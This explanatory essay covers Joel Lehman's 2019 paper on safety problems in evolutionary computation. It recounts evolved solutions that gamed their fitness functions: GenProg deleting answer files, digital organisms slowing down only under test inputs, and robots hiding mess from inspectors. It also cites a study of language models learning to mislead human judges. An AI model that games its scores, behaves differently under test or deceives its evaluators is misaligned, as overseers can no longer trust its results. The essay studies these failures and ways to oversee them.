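# Joel Lehman's research problems for safe evolutionary computation

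## Before 2019: evolved solutions that surprised their makers

Evolutionary computation is a family of search methods modelled on natural selection. A program keeps a population of candidate solutions to a problem, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats this for many generations. Engineers use it to design lenses and circuits, repair software and train robot controllers. Some biologists use it to study evolution, which is easier to do in a program than in nature.

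In *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019), Joel Lehman, then a researcher at Uber AI, asked what prevented evolutionary computation from being used routinely and safely in the real world. The paper built on stories collected in 2018 about evolved solutions that did something other than what their makers expected. It also built on a list of five accident problems in machine learning that researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley had compiled in 2016. The paper contains no experiments, so much of its evidence comes from the stories.

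### How an evolutionary algorithm works

Suppose the task is to make a legged robot walk. The robot's policy is a rule, often a neural network, that turns sensor readings into motor commands. A string of numbers defines the policy, and the evolutionary algorithm treats that string as a genome. The algorithm starts with a population of random genomes, most of which make the robot twitch or collapse. In each round, it copies the current parents' genomes and varies the copies by randomly nudging some of the numbers or splicing two parents together. It then scores each new robot on its attempt to walk and selects the highest scorers as the next parents. Karl Sims, who evolved a famous set of virtual creatures in 1994, typically kept 300 at a time, let the best fifth survive each round, and ran 50 to 100 rounds. He considered it a main benefit that nobody needs to understand how the resulting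 controller works.

The score comes from the fitness function, an automatic measure that stands in for the designer's goal. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a walking robot, for which the intuitive measure is how far it walks before it falls. But the program measures only distance, so a robot that rolls or flings itself forward gets the same credit per metre as one that walks. Selection uses only this score.

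Some evolutionary algorithms look for a variety of solutions rather than a single best score. Kenneth Stanley was breeding an alien face on Picbreeder, a platform for interactive evolution, in which people choose which candidates reproduce, when the face's eyes moved down and began to look like the wheels of a car. A few generations later he had a car, which he had not set out to breed. This led him to novelty search, which he and Lehman later formalized. Novelty search drops the objective and copies the candidates that differ most from the others, so a robot that falls in an unusual way may be selected over one that walks in an ordinary way. Quality diversity algorithms also select for performance, searching for many different solutions that are each good of their kind. MAP-Elites, one such algorithm, divides the possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best candidate in each, which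 for a robot produces a collection of different gaits.

Most of this happens in simulation. Lehman notes that trials on hardware are slow, tedious and expensive. They can also damage the robot or anything near it, while a physics simulator often runs much faster than real time. When a policy looks good enough, the researchers load it into a physical robot and test how well it performs despite the "reality gap", the mismatch between the simulator and the world. A smaller group of researchers practises embodied evolution, which runs the whole process on physical robots. This avoids the gap, but it means that every bad candidate acts in the real world.

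### The 2018 collection

Researchers in the field had long traded stories about evolved solutions that surprised them, mostly in laboratories and as comic relief in talks. Lehman and colleagues wanted to record these stories while the people involved could still vouch for them. They sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and selected 32 anecdotes from the work of more than 50 researchers. Everyone behind a selected submission became a co-author. They published the journal version in *Artificial Life* in 2020.

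They sorted the anecdotes into four categories. "Misspecified fitness functions" covers cases where the score did not match what the experimenter intended. "Unintended debugging" covers candidates that benefit from a fault in the software or hardware. "Exceeded experimenter expectations" covers legitimate solutions that the researchers had not considered or had thought impossible. The last category, convergence with biology, has little to do with safety. Its best-known case is Tierra, Thomas Ray's world of self-copying programs, which produced a complex ecology, including parasites, the first time it ran without crashing.

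Lehman and colleagues give three reasons why so little of this had reached print. Surprise is subjective, and many scientists think it doesn't belong in a paper. The odd results were usually unrelated to the research question or got in the way of answering it. Reviewers also often enforce the convention that a paper reports the final, successful experiments as if the researchers had run no others. A newcomer who reads only the published literature therefore sees the fitness functions that worked but not the earlier versions that failed.

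### Scores without the intended result

Sims built his creatures from connected blocks and evolved their bodies together with their control networks. For movement on land, he scored average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like motion but got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Falling converted their height into speed, and some somersaulted to make the speed last. To close the loophole, Sims first simulated each creature without friction or muscle force until its centre of mass stopped sinking, and only then measured its speed. Later runs produced creatures that crawled, hopped and shuffled.

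Peter Krcah, working with a different simulator, tried to evolve creatures that could jump. His first fitness function was the greatest height that the creature's centre of gravity reached. It produced some real jumpers, about 15 centimetres tall, that cleared about 7 centimetres, but also a few motionless towers whose centre of gravity was high from the start. Krcah then measured the greatest height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, a measure on which a motionless tower scores nothing. The new scores were almost ten times better, but they came from creatures with heavy heads on long thin poles, which kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole up into the air. The second function was a sensible repair, but it failed in the same way as the first, and Lehman and colleagues don't record a third.

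GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code, and its fitness function is the number of tests that a candidate program passes. MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a broken sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. The evolved repair always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another project, the tests compared a program's output with a file of correct answers. One candidate deleted the answer files, after which it and all its peers received full marks. When the researchers limited processor time to catch endless loops, some programs evolved to sleep forever, because sleeping uses no processor time. The collection draws these examples from a keynote by one of GenProg's developers, and Weimer (2013), in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, gives a fuller list of mishaps.

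The usual fix was a better test. When GenProg had five tests for repairing a small web server with a security hole in one function, it removed the function. After the researchers added a sixth test, it produced a good repair. Weimer summarized the lesson in a formula that sets the quality of a repair to the minimum of the technique's quality and the test suite's quality. He also suggested that anyone writing tests check whether they would pass an empty program, one that loops forever, or one that always crashes.

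Charles Ofria's case sounds the most like deceit. He was studying how digital organisms, small self-copying programs, cope with high mutation rates. Organisms that copied themselves faster left more descendants, without any fitness function. Ofria wanted to hold copying speed constant, so he paused the system at every mutation, measured the mutant's speed in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level for a time and then began to climb. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the population had evolved to stop copying when it received them. The organisms didn't need to represent a test or an examiner to do this. The filter removed every fast mutant except those that happened to be slow when given those inputs, so it selected for mutants with that trait.

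Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones. This helped, but copying speeds kept rising because the organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and an even chance of copying fast afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speed along each line of descent, instead of relying on a separate test, and removing in real time any organism that copied faster than its ancestors.

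In the cases filed under debugging, the fault was in the simulator. Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, where a hook catches a cable wound on two drums and the software sets the pressure on the drums. Candidates scored well if they stopped the aircraft with little mechanical stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They applied a force too large for the memory set aside to store it, so the number rolled over to zero, and the simulator scored zero force as a perfectly gentle landing. On a real deck, the same software would have been about the worst possible. The collection doesn't mention a patch, but it says the episode led Feldt to propose using evolution to find bugs in software, and his papers became early works in that field.

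Sims had met this too, because his simulator calculated motion in small time steps with a simple approximation, and its errors could build up when something moved fast. His swimmers gained energy from those errors by twitching small body parts very quickly, until he patched the physics. In a 1997 class competition at the University of Texas, an evolved player of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board won many games by opening with a move absurdly far away. Its opponents enlarged their model of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed.

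### Surprises that were valid solutions

Some of the surprises were good solutions to the task. In 1996 Thompson, in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, reported an experiment on a real reconfigurable chip. The task was to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using 100 logic cells and no clock. Many people thought this was impossible, because each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, around a hundred thousand times faster than the tones. Fitness was the difference between the circuit's average output voltages during the two tones. Thompson had to calibrate this measure carefully, because otherwise a circuit that only wired its input to its output got a small score, and the search stuck there. After two to three weeks and 5,000 generations, he had a circuit that did the job with 32 cells. Some of them had no wired path to the output, but the circuit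 performed worse when he froze them. Presumably they acted through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

In Thompson's original measurements, the circuit worked perfectly over the whole ten-degree range that had occurred during evolution, although Lehman and colleagues write that it worked only at the temperature of the laboratory. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the windows, the output flickered for a small fraction of the time on one of the two tones. The best circuit lost about 7 per cent of its fitness when it was moved to another part of the same chip, and 100 further generations restored perfect performance. The collection counts the circuit as a legitimate solution, which it was for the task Thompson set. It would not have satisfied a manufacturer who wanted the same design to run on a million chips, and Thompson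 proposed scoring future circuits on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages.

Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot that could adapt to a broken leg within two minutes, so they used MAP-Elites in simulation to build a large store of gaits. They sorted gaits by the fraction of time that each foot touched the ground, and the algorithm searched for the fastest gait in each combination. One combination required the robot to walk without any foot ever touching the ground. The team assumed that it would stay empty, but the algorithm found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Nothing was wrong with the simulator or the score, and such a gait might be useful for a robot with damaged feet. As with Sims's toppling towers, the search covered options that the designer had not thought of, and whether the result counts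 as a failure or an invention depends on what the designer would have said if asked.

### What the anecdotes can establish

The collection proves that such failures occur, which is enough to support the argument that a plausible fitness function may go wrong. Its examples come from experts' work in robotics, software repair, physics and games over more than two decades, and the researchers involved reported them first-hand. But the collection doesn't show how often such failures happen, because nobody knows how many evolutionary runs went as planned in the same period. The people who answered the call had a story to tell, and the organisers picked what they call a "greatest hits" from the answers, so the collection may make surprises seem more common than they are. The publishing habits described above have the opposite effect, since they hid an unknown number of cases. Lehman and colleagues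 conclude that surprise is common rather than exceptional, which may well be right, but 32 stories chosen for their interest are not enough to establish it. They suggest surveying practitioners on how often they experience surprise, which would at least help estimate the rate.

For program repair there is something closer to a count. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined the patches reported for GenProg and two similar systems. Because of errors in the evaluation software, most of the patches did not give correct outputs even on the tests meant to validate them. The overwhelming majority were not correct repairs and amounted to deleting functionality, as in the web server case. GenProg's developers agree that tests are always partial, so some incorrect program will always pass them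 (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025, *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*). But they dispute how much a deletion matters. In their own trial on a web server, a repair disabled part of a function, and the number of responses it changed was not statistically distinguishable from zero. High scores without correct repairs were therefore the normal outcome in this one application, with this kind of fitness function, but it is unknown whether the same holds for walking robots.

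### Five problems from machine learning

While these stories were still circulating by word of mouth, mainstream machine learning researchers had begun to sort similar failures by cause. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) define an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour caused by an AI system's poor design, and illustrate it with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

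Two of their five problems come from a wrong objective. A negative side effect is harm done on the way to the goal that the objective doesn't account for, such as the robot knocking over a vase to clean faster. Reward hacking means scoring high without achieving what the designer wanted. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its own vision. The problem of scalable oversight arises when designers can recognise good behaviour but checking it often is impractical, so the robot has to treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper without asking the staff every time.

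The remaining two problems can arise even when the objective is right. Safe exploration is the problem of learning without catastrophic experiments. The robot should try different mopping strategies, but never put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Distributional shift is a difference between the situations a system meets in training and those it meets in use. For example, habits a robot forms in an office can be dangerous on a factory floor.

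Amodei and colleagues wrote about supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards by trial and error. They thought other kinds of AI would probably have similar problems, but did not cover those systems. Lehman kept their five headings and their cleaning robot, and assumed that the robot's controller had evolved.

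## The 2019 paper: wrong goals and costly supervision

Lehman wrote the paper for Genetic Programming Theory and Practice, a workshop that met at Michigan State University from 16 to 19 May 2019. Genetic programming is the branch of evolutionary computation that evolves programs and formulas. Much of the proceedings, *Genetic Programming Theory and Practice XVII* (edited by Banzhaf, Goodman and colleagues, 2020), covers large applications in science, finance and insurance. The readers therefore knew evolutionary computation well and often used it on practical problems, but few worked on AI safety.

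Lehman gave evolutionary computation researchers three reasons to take an interest in safety. They hope to supply dependable solutions to real problems, but can't do so while their benchmarks leave out real-world complications. They also have tools that safety researchers could use. For example, a quality diversity algorithm can generate many different test situations and so expose rare failures in a system someone else trained. Finally, natural evolution has already dealt with similar problems, for instance by producing forms of cooperation that limit the harm social animals do to one another.

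The paper's running example is a cleaning robot with an evolved controller, but the argument also covers models that only make predictions. Lehman's example is credit scoring, where genetic programming can evolve a formula to fit data on past borrowers, with accuracy on those data as the fitness function. The lender wants to allocate loans efficiently while respecting the law and moral norms. Accuracy doesn't reflect the different consequences of refusing a sound borrower and lending to an unsound one, and a formula may become more accurate by using a borrower's race. The formula does harm once a bank uses it to make lending decisions.

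Lehman treats the robot and the formula as examples of the value alignment problem, which is how to make what a system optimizes match what people care about. Nobody in evolutionary computation has a procedure for writing a fitness function that includes all the relevant background. Even a correct function would not be enough, because a search can get stuck on a policy that scores better than its close variants but is still unacceptable.

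### Negative side effects

A fitness function can describe the goal correctly and still omit the harm done on the way. Suppose it scores robots on how quickly they cross an office, and a vase stands on the shortest route. A mutant that drives through the vase arrives a second before its parent, so the algorithm favors it. Even a tiny advantage can be enough, as Amodei and colleagues point out, because the function doesn't penalize breaking the vase.

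An engineer who thinks of the vase can subtract points for breaking it, but would also have to think of the electrical sockets, the walls and everything else in the building. Lehman calls anticipating all of this unrealistic, and tedious at best. People bring a great deal of knowledge about what is fragile or valuable to a request like "clean the office", but very little of it gets into the score.

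Most published experiments don't include a vase or anything like it that a robot could break. A typical study puts a simulated wheeled robot in an enclosure with walls and a few objects that the task requires, such as a light switch or tokens to collect. Researchers have good reason to keep these worlds simple, since richer ones are harder to model, take more computing, and usually have nothing to do with the research question. When they move a policy to a physical robot, they tend to build an arena that resembles the simulation, run the transfer once and watch it closely. The absence of accidents under these conditions is poor evidence that a robot would be safe working among people every day. Lehman proposes simulated worlds that include things robots can harm, so that robots can evolve to avoid harming them.

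He also points to two ideas from machine learning. One is an impact penalty, which lowers the score according to how much the robot changes its surroundings. Amodei and colleagues had already shown why this is hard to define. If the penalty measures how far the room is from its initial state, the best policy also resists changes that other people make. Comparing the room with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing avoids this, but doing nothing is an odd baseline for a robot that is carrying a heavy box. The result also depends on how the designer describes the room, since a spinning fan can count as a constant state or as continual change. Amodei and colleagues suggest learning the penalty from many tasks, because knocking over furniture is bad whether a robot is painting or cleaning. An evolutionary algorithm could use such a penalty fairly easily, as it needs only one number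 at the end of a trial. The penalty's weight would still be hard to set for a cleaning robot, whose job is to change the room, because too heavy a penalty would give the best score to a robot that stays still.

The other idea is satisficing, which means accepting any candidate that is good enough instead of always preferring a higher score. It is meant to reduce side effects, which may often come from extreme optimization. One evolutionary version would give the same score to every robot that crosses the office within a minute. The robot that breaks the vase would then lose its advantage, but the robot that drives around the vase wouldn't gain one, so vase-breakers could still persist by chance. Lehman says both ideas might be adapted, but he doesn't work out a design for either. His own suggestion is interactive evolution, in which a person who sees the broken vase can decline to breed from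 that robot.

### Reward hacking

Unlike the vase-breaking robot, which does reach its destination, a robot that hacks its reward raises its score without doing its job. If a cleaning robot earns points for each mess it clears, a mutant that happens to tip over a bin and then sweeps up the contents outscores a robot that keeps a tidy room tidy. After more rounds of copying and mutation, the mutant's descendants can come to tip over bins routinely.

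Lehman relates this to Goodhart's law, the observation in economics that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot. The amount of bleach it uses may ordinarily track how much it cleans, but once bleach use is the target, the robot can score well by pouring bleach down the drain. Lehman's historical example is colonial Hanoi, where the French administration tried to exterminate rats by paying residents for rat tails, and people started farming rats. He concludes that people habitually overrate their ability to design incentives. The comparison supports this, although the rat farmers understood the bounty and planned around it, while an evolved robot needs only a lucky mutation that its score rewards.

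Researchers in evolutionary computation usually fix a flawed fitness function by patching it and running the search again, but the patch may open another loophole, as it did with Krcah's jumpers. In a case Lehman and colleagues collected, a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched their energy model, the next results broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Papers seldom report such attempts, so Lehman suspects his field underestimates how common reward hacking is.

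Lehman would rather rely less on hand-written scores, and again suggests interactive evolution. People can also demonstrate acceptable behaviour or give advice during the search, and he suggests an evolutionary form of imitation learning, in which candidates score well by imitating an expert. A third possibility is to train a model to predict human judgements and use its predictions as the fitness function.

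Each of these approaches has a drawback. A robot scored on its resemblance to a human demonstrator gets no credit for an unfamiliar solution, though finding such solutions is one reason to use evolution. A model of human preference is itself a fitness function, and it can be wrong. Amodei and colleagues warn that a learned reward function may give absurdly high values to some unusual inputs. An evolutionary search is good at finding those inputs because it copies the highest scorers.

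### Scalable oversight

Sometimes the designers do have an accurate score, but using it often is impractical. They could test how dirty the carpet is before and after each of the cleaning robot's trials, but it is much easier to have someone glance at the room or have the robot weigh the dirt it collects. In Lehman's examples, a robot scored on collected dirt may knock over a plant to get more, and a robot scored on a glance may hide the mess under a rug. Scalable oversight means combining frequent scores from easier measures with occasional accurate ones so that the final behaviour is acceptable.

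In evolutionary computation, the problem arises as soon as someone tries to score physical robots. Onboard sensors, ceiling cameras and the time people can spare determine which fitness functions are possible. The problem seldom appears in the literature, because researchers are unlikely to pursue or publish an experiment if no easily measured score works for it.

The closest existing work uses surrogate models, which learn to predict an expensive score from the candidates already tested. Lehman is most interested in surrogates that also choose which candidates get the expensive test. His example is the algorithm that Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2018) describe in *Data-Efficient Design Exploration through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination*. They wanted a wide range of wing cross-sections with low drag. They first tested 50 designs in an airflow simulator and fitted a statistical model that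 gives each untested design *x* a predicted score μ(*x*) and an uncertainty σ(*x*). MAP-Elites then searched for designs with a high value of

μ(*x*) + κσ(*x*),

where κ sets how much uncertainty counts. The algorithm picked ten designs from across the resulting map, tested them in the simulator, refitted the model and repeated the cycle until it had used 1,000 tests. Ordinary MAP-Elites did not match the results with 100,000 tests. The simulator, however, returns the same drag figure however good a design looks, and a human inspector is a less steady reference.

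An example shows why Lehman wants something like this for human judgement. Suppose a run breeds 200 office robots in each of 100 generations, which makes 20,000 evaluations. A person who spent five minutes inspecting each robot would need about 1,667 hours, close to a full working year. Inspecting 1 per cent would take about 17 hours, but that covers only two robots per generation and leaves the surrogate to evaluate the other 198.

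If the best fifth of the 200 robots survive, the surrogate has to place the right 40 above the cutoff and pick the right two for inspection. Its exact scores matter little. Suppose two of the robots hide dirt. Two random inspections have about a 2 per cent chance of including at least one of them. A surrogate trained on visible dirt ranks both near the top, so the algorithm copies them. The inspections should therefore go to robots with high predicted scores, where a mistake spreads fastest, and to robots unlike any inspected before, where a mistake is most likely.

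Hanawa, Harada and Miura (2025), in *Impact of Surrogate Model Accuracy on Performance and Model Management Strategy*, measured how accurate the ranking has to be. They built an artificial surrogate that computed which of two candidates was truly better, then flipped the answer with a fixed probability. On six standard test functions, a surrogate that was right half the time was of little use. Gains appeared from about 60 per cent accuracy and, with two of the three methods, levelled off at around 70 to 80 per cent. The method nearest to the office example bred 30 generations on the surrogate alone before each true test. It was usually the best of the three from 60 per cent upwards, but the worst at 50 per cent, because the errors repeatedly misled the search.

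Hanawa and colleagues obtained the sixty per cent figure with errors spread evenly at random, and they note that a real surrogate is more accurate in some regions than in others. A model could rank nearly every pair of honest robots correctly and still overrate each robot that hides dirt, and selection would then fill the population with robots that hide dirt. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models as Surrogates in Expensive Evolutionary Optimization*, call such overrated regions "false optima". The danger is greatest when no new true tests can be run to correct the model.

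Better average accuracy doesn't guarantee a better search either. On five problems with 1,000 variables, Han and colleagues replaced a simple surrogate with a large pretrained one. The new model predicted more accurately in most comparisons, yet the search did significantly worse on all five problems. Far from the known data, the new model predicted values close to the average, which gave the search little guidance, whereas the old model's wild extrapolations had led the search to explore new regions. Testing the office robot's surrogate on ordinary robots would therefore reveal little about how well it guides a search.

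Amodei and colleagues had proposed a different route, semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its true reward on only a small part of its experience. It has to learn when to request a reward and which easily obtained signals predict it. Lehman doubts that this carries over easily to evolutionary algorithms. Standard reinforcement learning gives a reward after each action, while an evolutionary algorithm usually gives one score for a whole trial, and a low score for an afternoon's cleaning doesn't identify the moment when the robot lifted the rug. He suggests training a model to assign fitness from the robot's stream of sensor readings and motor commands. The obstacle is smaller than he makes it sound, because Amodei and colleagues also allow for rewards on whole episodes, and predicting those is very close to what a surrogate already does.

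### Are these only experimenters' mistakes?

For simulation, Lehman largely accepts the objection that every case so far is a badly written fitness function that needs debugging. A hacked score there wastes some time and computation but does no other harm. Debugging by trial and error is riskier in the real world. If a robot evolves in an office with people in it, even the first version of the fitness function must not cause harm.

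Amodei and colleagues add that wrong objectives have common causes, such as goals that a robot can only partly observe, so a remedy for one cause may help with many tasks. This is another reason not to leave the problem to each designer.

The reply is convincing for embodied evolution and for policies that continue to evolve after they leave the simulator. It is less convincing where engineers evolve a policy entirely in simulation and test it thoroughly before use. Even there, debugging removes only the faults that appear in simulation. If the simulator doesn't include a vase, for example, testing won't reveal that the robot might break one. Lehman cites no accident with an evolved robot, and he grants that the risk may still be minor in many domains.

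### Can people do the selecting?

Lehman recommends interactive evolution for both side effects and reward hacking, and suggests that some form of it could help with nearly all five problems. He reasons that many safety problems arise because people set up the genome and the fitness function and then have no further input.

People get tired, though. Takagi (2001), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, surveyed about 250 papers and put the usual limit at 10 or 20 generations, compared with 100 in the office example. The population must also be small enough for the user to see the candidates on one screen or remember them one after another. Lehman acknowledges the fatigue and suggests getting around it with surrogate models or by sharing the work among many people, as Picbreeder does. Quiroz, Louis and colleagues, in *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation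 of Population Subsets*, had the user pick a favourite from a small subset every few generations, and report about a tenfold cut in human evaluations. A cut of that size would still leave the office run with 2,000 inspections, or 167 hours. Sharing the work is less suitable for safety than for pictures, because it does no harm if two people breeding pictures want different things, but one breeder may keep a robot that another would have rejected.

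The rug is a harder problem, because even a rested inspector can miss the dirt under it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found the same failure in text. They trained language models on automatic stand-ins for human approval, then gave people three minutes to judge each answer to a reading question and ten to judge each program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. On the programming task, the judges' error rate rose from 31 to 46 per cent, and some faulty programs passed every test the judges wrote. The models were small and trained by reinforcement learning, and the judges had little time. But an inspector with five minutes per robot also has little time, and breeding from whatever the inspector approves creates the same pressure to win approval.

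Amodei and colleagues offer a partial solution, which is to treat a rare but thorough evaluation as the true reward. Hiding a mess then brings no lasting gain, because the user's pleased reaction no longer predicts the reward. Lehman adopts the same combination of easily obtained scores and accurate ones. This catches a mess swept under the rug only if the thorough inspection includes looking there, and he proposes no way to find hiding places the inspector hasn't thought of.

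## The 2019 paper: harm during learning and after deployment

Even a fitness function that penalizes every kind of damage would not protect the vase while the robot is evolving. The penalty lowers the score of a robot that has already broken the vase, so the algorithm copies that robot less often. If one mutant in a hundred does something harmful, the 20,000 evaluations in the office example would include about 200 accidents. Safe exploration is the problem of preventing such accidents during learning.

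### Safe exploration

Lehman describes two ways exploration can cause an accident. One is through evolved policies that keep learning during the robot's lifetime. For example, a robot might evolve to search any building for a particular object, and a search strategy that worked in the training buildings could make it fall down a staircase in a new one.

Other policies are fixed, but engineers keep mutating them on real hardware. A robot that walks well in simulation may walk less well on a real floor, so the engineers try mutants of its policy, hoping to find one that walks better. A mutant of a safe policy may be unsafe. In an experiment from *Proximal Distilled Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2019), most ordinary random mutations of ten parent policies for a simulated walker called Ant produced offspring that scored near or below zero.

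A mutant also follows its altered policy for a whole trial, whereas the random actions many reinforcement learning agents use to explore each last one time step. Amodei and colleagues warn that such sustained exploration could do more harm than isolated random actions.

Lehman argues that learning what is unsafe seems to require either an accurate model of the world that reliably identifies catastrophes, labelled data on every possible cause of danger, or an overseer who blocks unsafe actions as the robot gains experience. The first two require extensive knowledge of the domain, and the third requires people's time. He concludes that safe exploration may be impossible without some human oversight.

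Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested the overseer on three Atari games. For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched a reinforcement learning agent play and blocked any action about to cause an outcome the researchers had defined as catastrophic. A classifier trained on the person's decisions then took over. In two games with simple catastrophes, such as moving the paddle too near the bottom of the screen, the agent caused none. In the third, where any death on the first level counted as a catastrophe, deaths fell about fiftyfold but did not stop. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

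The classifier for the game Pong also blocked every catastrophe when the researchers applied it to other agents, including one they had trained to seek catastrophes. This is encouraging for evolutionary computation, where a whole population of different policies needs supervision. But every catastrophe in these games could be avoided at the last moment, while it may be too late to stop a walking robot from falling once it has lost its balance. The researchers also estimated that other Atari games would take years of human time. Work on real robots still relies on people. *UniIntervene++* (2026), for example, describes a system in which software decides when to intervene and a human can take over if that fails.

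Lehman's three options, as he words them, leave out bounded exploration, which Amodei and colleagues also list. An engineer who knows that a quadcopter can recover from any mistake high above the ground can let it experiment there, without a full model of the world or a list of dangers. Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025), in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, did something similar with a real four-legged robot, which learned a range of gaits from five hours of data. They defined a set of safe states by hand, requiring an upright posture, and trained the policy to keep the expected cost of leaving that set at or below zero. This discourages falls during learning but doesn't rule them out, and a person still had to bring the robot back when it left its arena. The method searches for diverse gaits, as quality diversity does, but uses reinforcement learning because evolutionary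 algorithms tend to need too many trials on physical robots.

The requirement for data on every danger is also too strong. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. If μₜ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step *t*, given that none has happened yet, the probability of getting through *T* steps is

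μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

An agent that is 99.9 per cent safe at each of 1,000 steps has only a 37 per cent chance of finishing without a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent must either constantly ask a mentor for help or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. If the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, and advice for one situation also works in similar ones, the agent can ask less and less often and still become almost as safe as the mentor.

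Plaut and colleagues also cite methods that need no mentor, but these start from a policy known to be safe, reset the agent periodically and let it observe the safety costs. All these alternatives depend on knowledge that someone supplies, so a weaker version of Lehman's conclusion still holds, in which people have to contribute some knowledge but not a complete account of the dangers.

### Less disruptive mutations

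Lehman suggests adapting methods that make mutations less disruptive, on the assumption that larger changes to a safe policy are more likely to ruin it. *Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) presents one such method for evolving large neural networks, in which random changes to thousands of weights usually destroy the abilities inherited from the parent.

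Their method records the inputs that the parent network received during its trial. Let *w* be the parent's weights, δ a proposed random change to them, and *X*ᵢ one of *I* recorded inputs. The change in the network's behaviour is

Divergence(δ; *w*) = (1/*I*) Σᵢ Σₖ [NN(*X*ᵢ; *w*)ₖ − NN(*X*ᵢ; *w* + δ)ₖ]²,

where *k* runs over the outputs, such as motor commands. This is the average squared difference between what parent and child would do with the same inputs. To keep it small without further trials, the method calculates the gradient of each output with respect to each weight, which is how fast the output changes as the weight changes. Averaging the absolute gradients over the inputs and combining them over the outputs gives each weight a sensitivity

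*s* = √( Σₖ [ (1/*I*) Σᵢ |∇NN(*X*ᵢ)ₖ| ]² ),

and the method divides the proposed change by it:

δ_adjusted = δ / *s*.

The paper includes a toy network with two outputs, *y*₀ = 100*w*₀*x*₀ and *y*₁ = 0.1*w*₁*x*₁. With both inputs at 1, adding 0.01 to each weight changes *y*₀ by 1 and *y*₁ by 0.001. Dividing each weight change by its sensitivity (100 for *w*₀ and 0.1 for *w*₁) gives changes of 0.0001 and 0.1, so each output changes by 0.01.

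In one test, networks had to judge whether a sequence of four bits contained an odd number of ones. Ordinary mutation succeeded in 17 of 20 runs, while two versions of the gradient method succeeded in all 20 and were faster. The finished networks also kept significantly more of their performance when the researchers mutated them again with the gradient method. In a maze task with a 16-layer network, only the version described above succeeded in every run.

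"Safe" means that the child still works much as its parent did. The calculation uses no information about reward or harm. If the parent passes a few centimetres from a staircase, a slight change in steering can send the child over the edge, and if the parent tips over bins, the child probably will too. The calculation also covers only the recorded inputs. If a weight hardly affected the parent's outputs on those inputs, its sensitivity is near zero, so the formula allows a very large change to it. That weight may matter a lot in a situation that wasn't recorded, such as the first time a human child walks into the room.

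Some evidence supports the assumption that smaller changes are less ruinous. In the Ant experiment, gentler mutations often produced offspring that scored higher than their parents. But in a simulated ecology in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025), the population died out when mutations were too small for new behaviour to develop, as well as when they were very large. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, mentions a different "safe mutation" that uses unsafe states the agent has already visited to find safer actions. This method does account for danger, but only after the agent has encountered it.

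### Distributional shift

Evolutionary robotics experiments often test a robot only in the situations where it evolved. A high score is then weak evidence of how the robot will behave elsewhere. Similarly, Thompson's circuit became less reliable outside the temperatures at which it had evolved.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small example in which an agent on a grid has to cross a lake of lava by a bridge. After training, the bridge moves up or down by one cell. An agent that memorized the route walks into the lava, while one that senses the lava can adjust. The agent loses a point for every step, so training favours the shortest route over the one with the most room for error.

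Lehman lists several areas of research that might help. Some researchers change the environment during evolution so that the population keeps adapting. This may favour evolvable genomes, whose mutations tend to produce varied and useful offspring. Others evolve policies that learn quickly from their own mistakes. None of this prevents the first mistake. Amodei and colleagues imagine an office robot that has never seen a pet and tries to wash one with soap. After that, further evolution might produce descendants that leave pets alone, and a robot that learns might not do it again. Continuing evolution on working robots also brings back the problem of safe exploration.

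Handing over control is meant to prevent that first mistake. Lehman takes the idea from Inverse Reward Design, a 2017 method that treats the designer's reward function as reliable only for the situations the designer had in mind. In an unfamiliar situation, the robot would ask a person for guidance or switch to a policy known to be safe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) formalizes this with an agent that acts normally when its situation is close to one it has asked about before and otherwise asks for help.

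The robot must first detect that a situation is unfamiliar. Amodei and colleagues warn that a trained model may be confidently wrong on unusual inputs, so a safety check that relies on such a model can fail unnoticed. The backup policy must also be safe in the new situation. For example, stopping is usually safe on a carpet but not in front of a fire exit.

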